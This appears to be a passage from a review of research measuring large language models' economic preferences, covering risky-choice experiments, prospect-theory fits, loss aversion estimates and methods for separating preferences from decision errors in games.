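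Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions about preferences, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. This seems to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models come closer to expected utility. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes larger models answer more like people. The questions are also famous, so a larger model may have learned the usual answers. Both results could be right, because Mazeika and colleagues measured average errors over lotteries that weren't designed to provoke departures from expected utility.

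In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine models choose between a sure amount and an even chance of two outcomes, with stakes of up to £12. Five models nearly always chose the option with the higher average payout. They took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when its average was higher than the sure amount and at most 10 per cent when it was lower. When the gamble's average equalled the sure amount, most models preferred the sure amount. Formulas from prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine models. Loss aversion was weak, with estimates between 0.88 and 1.59, where 1 means none and Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for people is 2.25.

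None of the fitted "prospect theory" formulas contains a probability weighting function, so the name could mislead. They multiply the value of each gain or loss by its ordinary probability, so they are expected utility formulas in which utility depends on gains and losses instead of final wealth. A model that followed one exactly would satisfy the independence axiom and so couldn't make the Allais choices.

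These gambles also could not have revealed the shape of a weighting function, because every probability was one half. Suppose a model treats a sure £4.20 as equal to an even chance of £10 or nothing. It may value money in proportion to its amount and give the even chance a weight of 0.42, or it may give the chance a weight of 0.5 and value £x at x^0.8. Weights could also affect the estimates of loss aversion. If a model values money in proportion to its amount, has no loss aversion and has Tversky and Kahneman's weights for even chances of gains and losses, fitting a formula without weights will give a loss aversion estimate of about 1.08 instead of 1. Detecting a weighting function would require gambles with many different probabilities.

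Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how good or bad each outcome would feel. When Kimi K2.5 rated each gain in a separate prompt, its ratings implied that £10 was only 1.6 times as good as £1. When it rated all the outcomes together, £10 was about 9 times as good. GPT-5 nano's ratings changed in a similar way. The spacing of a scale built from these ratings would therefore depend on whether the models rated the outcomes separately or together.

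### Separating preferences from errors

An agent may choose an option because it prefers it or because it makes a mistake. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by fitting a utility function and a description of errors together. The utility function has weights for the language model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The description of errors allows the model to look only one step ahead, give less weight to later rounds, repeat its last action, or sometimes answer at random. It also includes a precision parameter β, with which the model chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value).

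These explanations predict different patterns. Suppose a model gives its partner a token 30 per cent of the time, although this lowers its own payoff. If it cares only about itself but has low precision, doubling the stakes should reduce giving to about 16 per cent, because errors that lose more are rarer. If it instead answers at random 60 per cent of the time and otherwise keeps the token, giving should stay at 30 per cent. If it cares about its partner, giving should rise when the partner gains more and the model's own loss stays the same. Abels and colleagues therefore varied the payoffs across 500 scenarios in each of three games, and repeated 100 of the scenarios ten times to see how much the choices varied.

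No amount of choice data can determine the scale of the utilities, because doubling every utility and halving the precision leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Abels and colleagues therefore had to fix the overall size of the weights. The fitted weights show how a model trades one outcome against another, but not the absolute strength of its preference for any of them.

They also gave the three models they studied 15 tests of preferences, ten established and five new, in which each decision stands alone. In these tests, the models gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own. In the games, they gave it almost no weight, and they usually gave the environment less weight than in the tests. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because the models still earned more for themselves than the tests had predicted in the last round of a game, when there is nothing left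 to plan for.

In further experiments, Abels and colleagues instructed the models to adopt particular priorities, such as caring only about the environment. A fit from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly. Predicting choices across games is better evidence of a lasting tendency than consistent answers to one kind of question. But the tendency varied in strength between games. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in a game about avoiding a shared disaster and 0.423 in one about managing a shared resource.

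Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and errors together doesn't prove that there is only one way to separate them. The result also depends on which motives the utility function includes. A model may keep its tokens because it gives little weight to its partner's payoff, or because it is following what it has inferred about how people are supposed to play games. Their utility function has no term for the second motive, so the fit would count it as selfishness.
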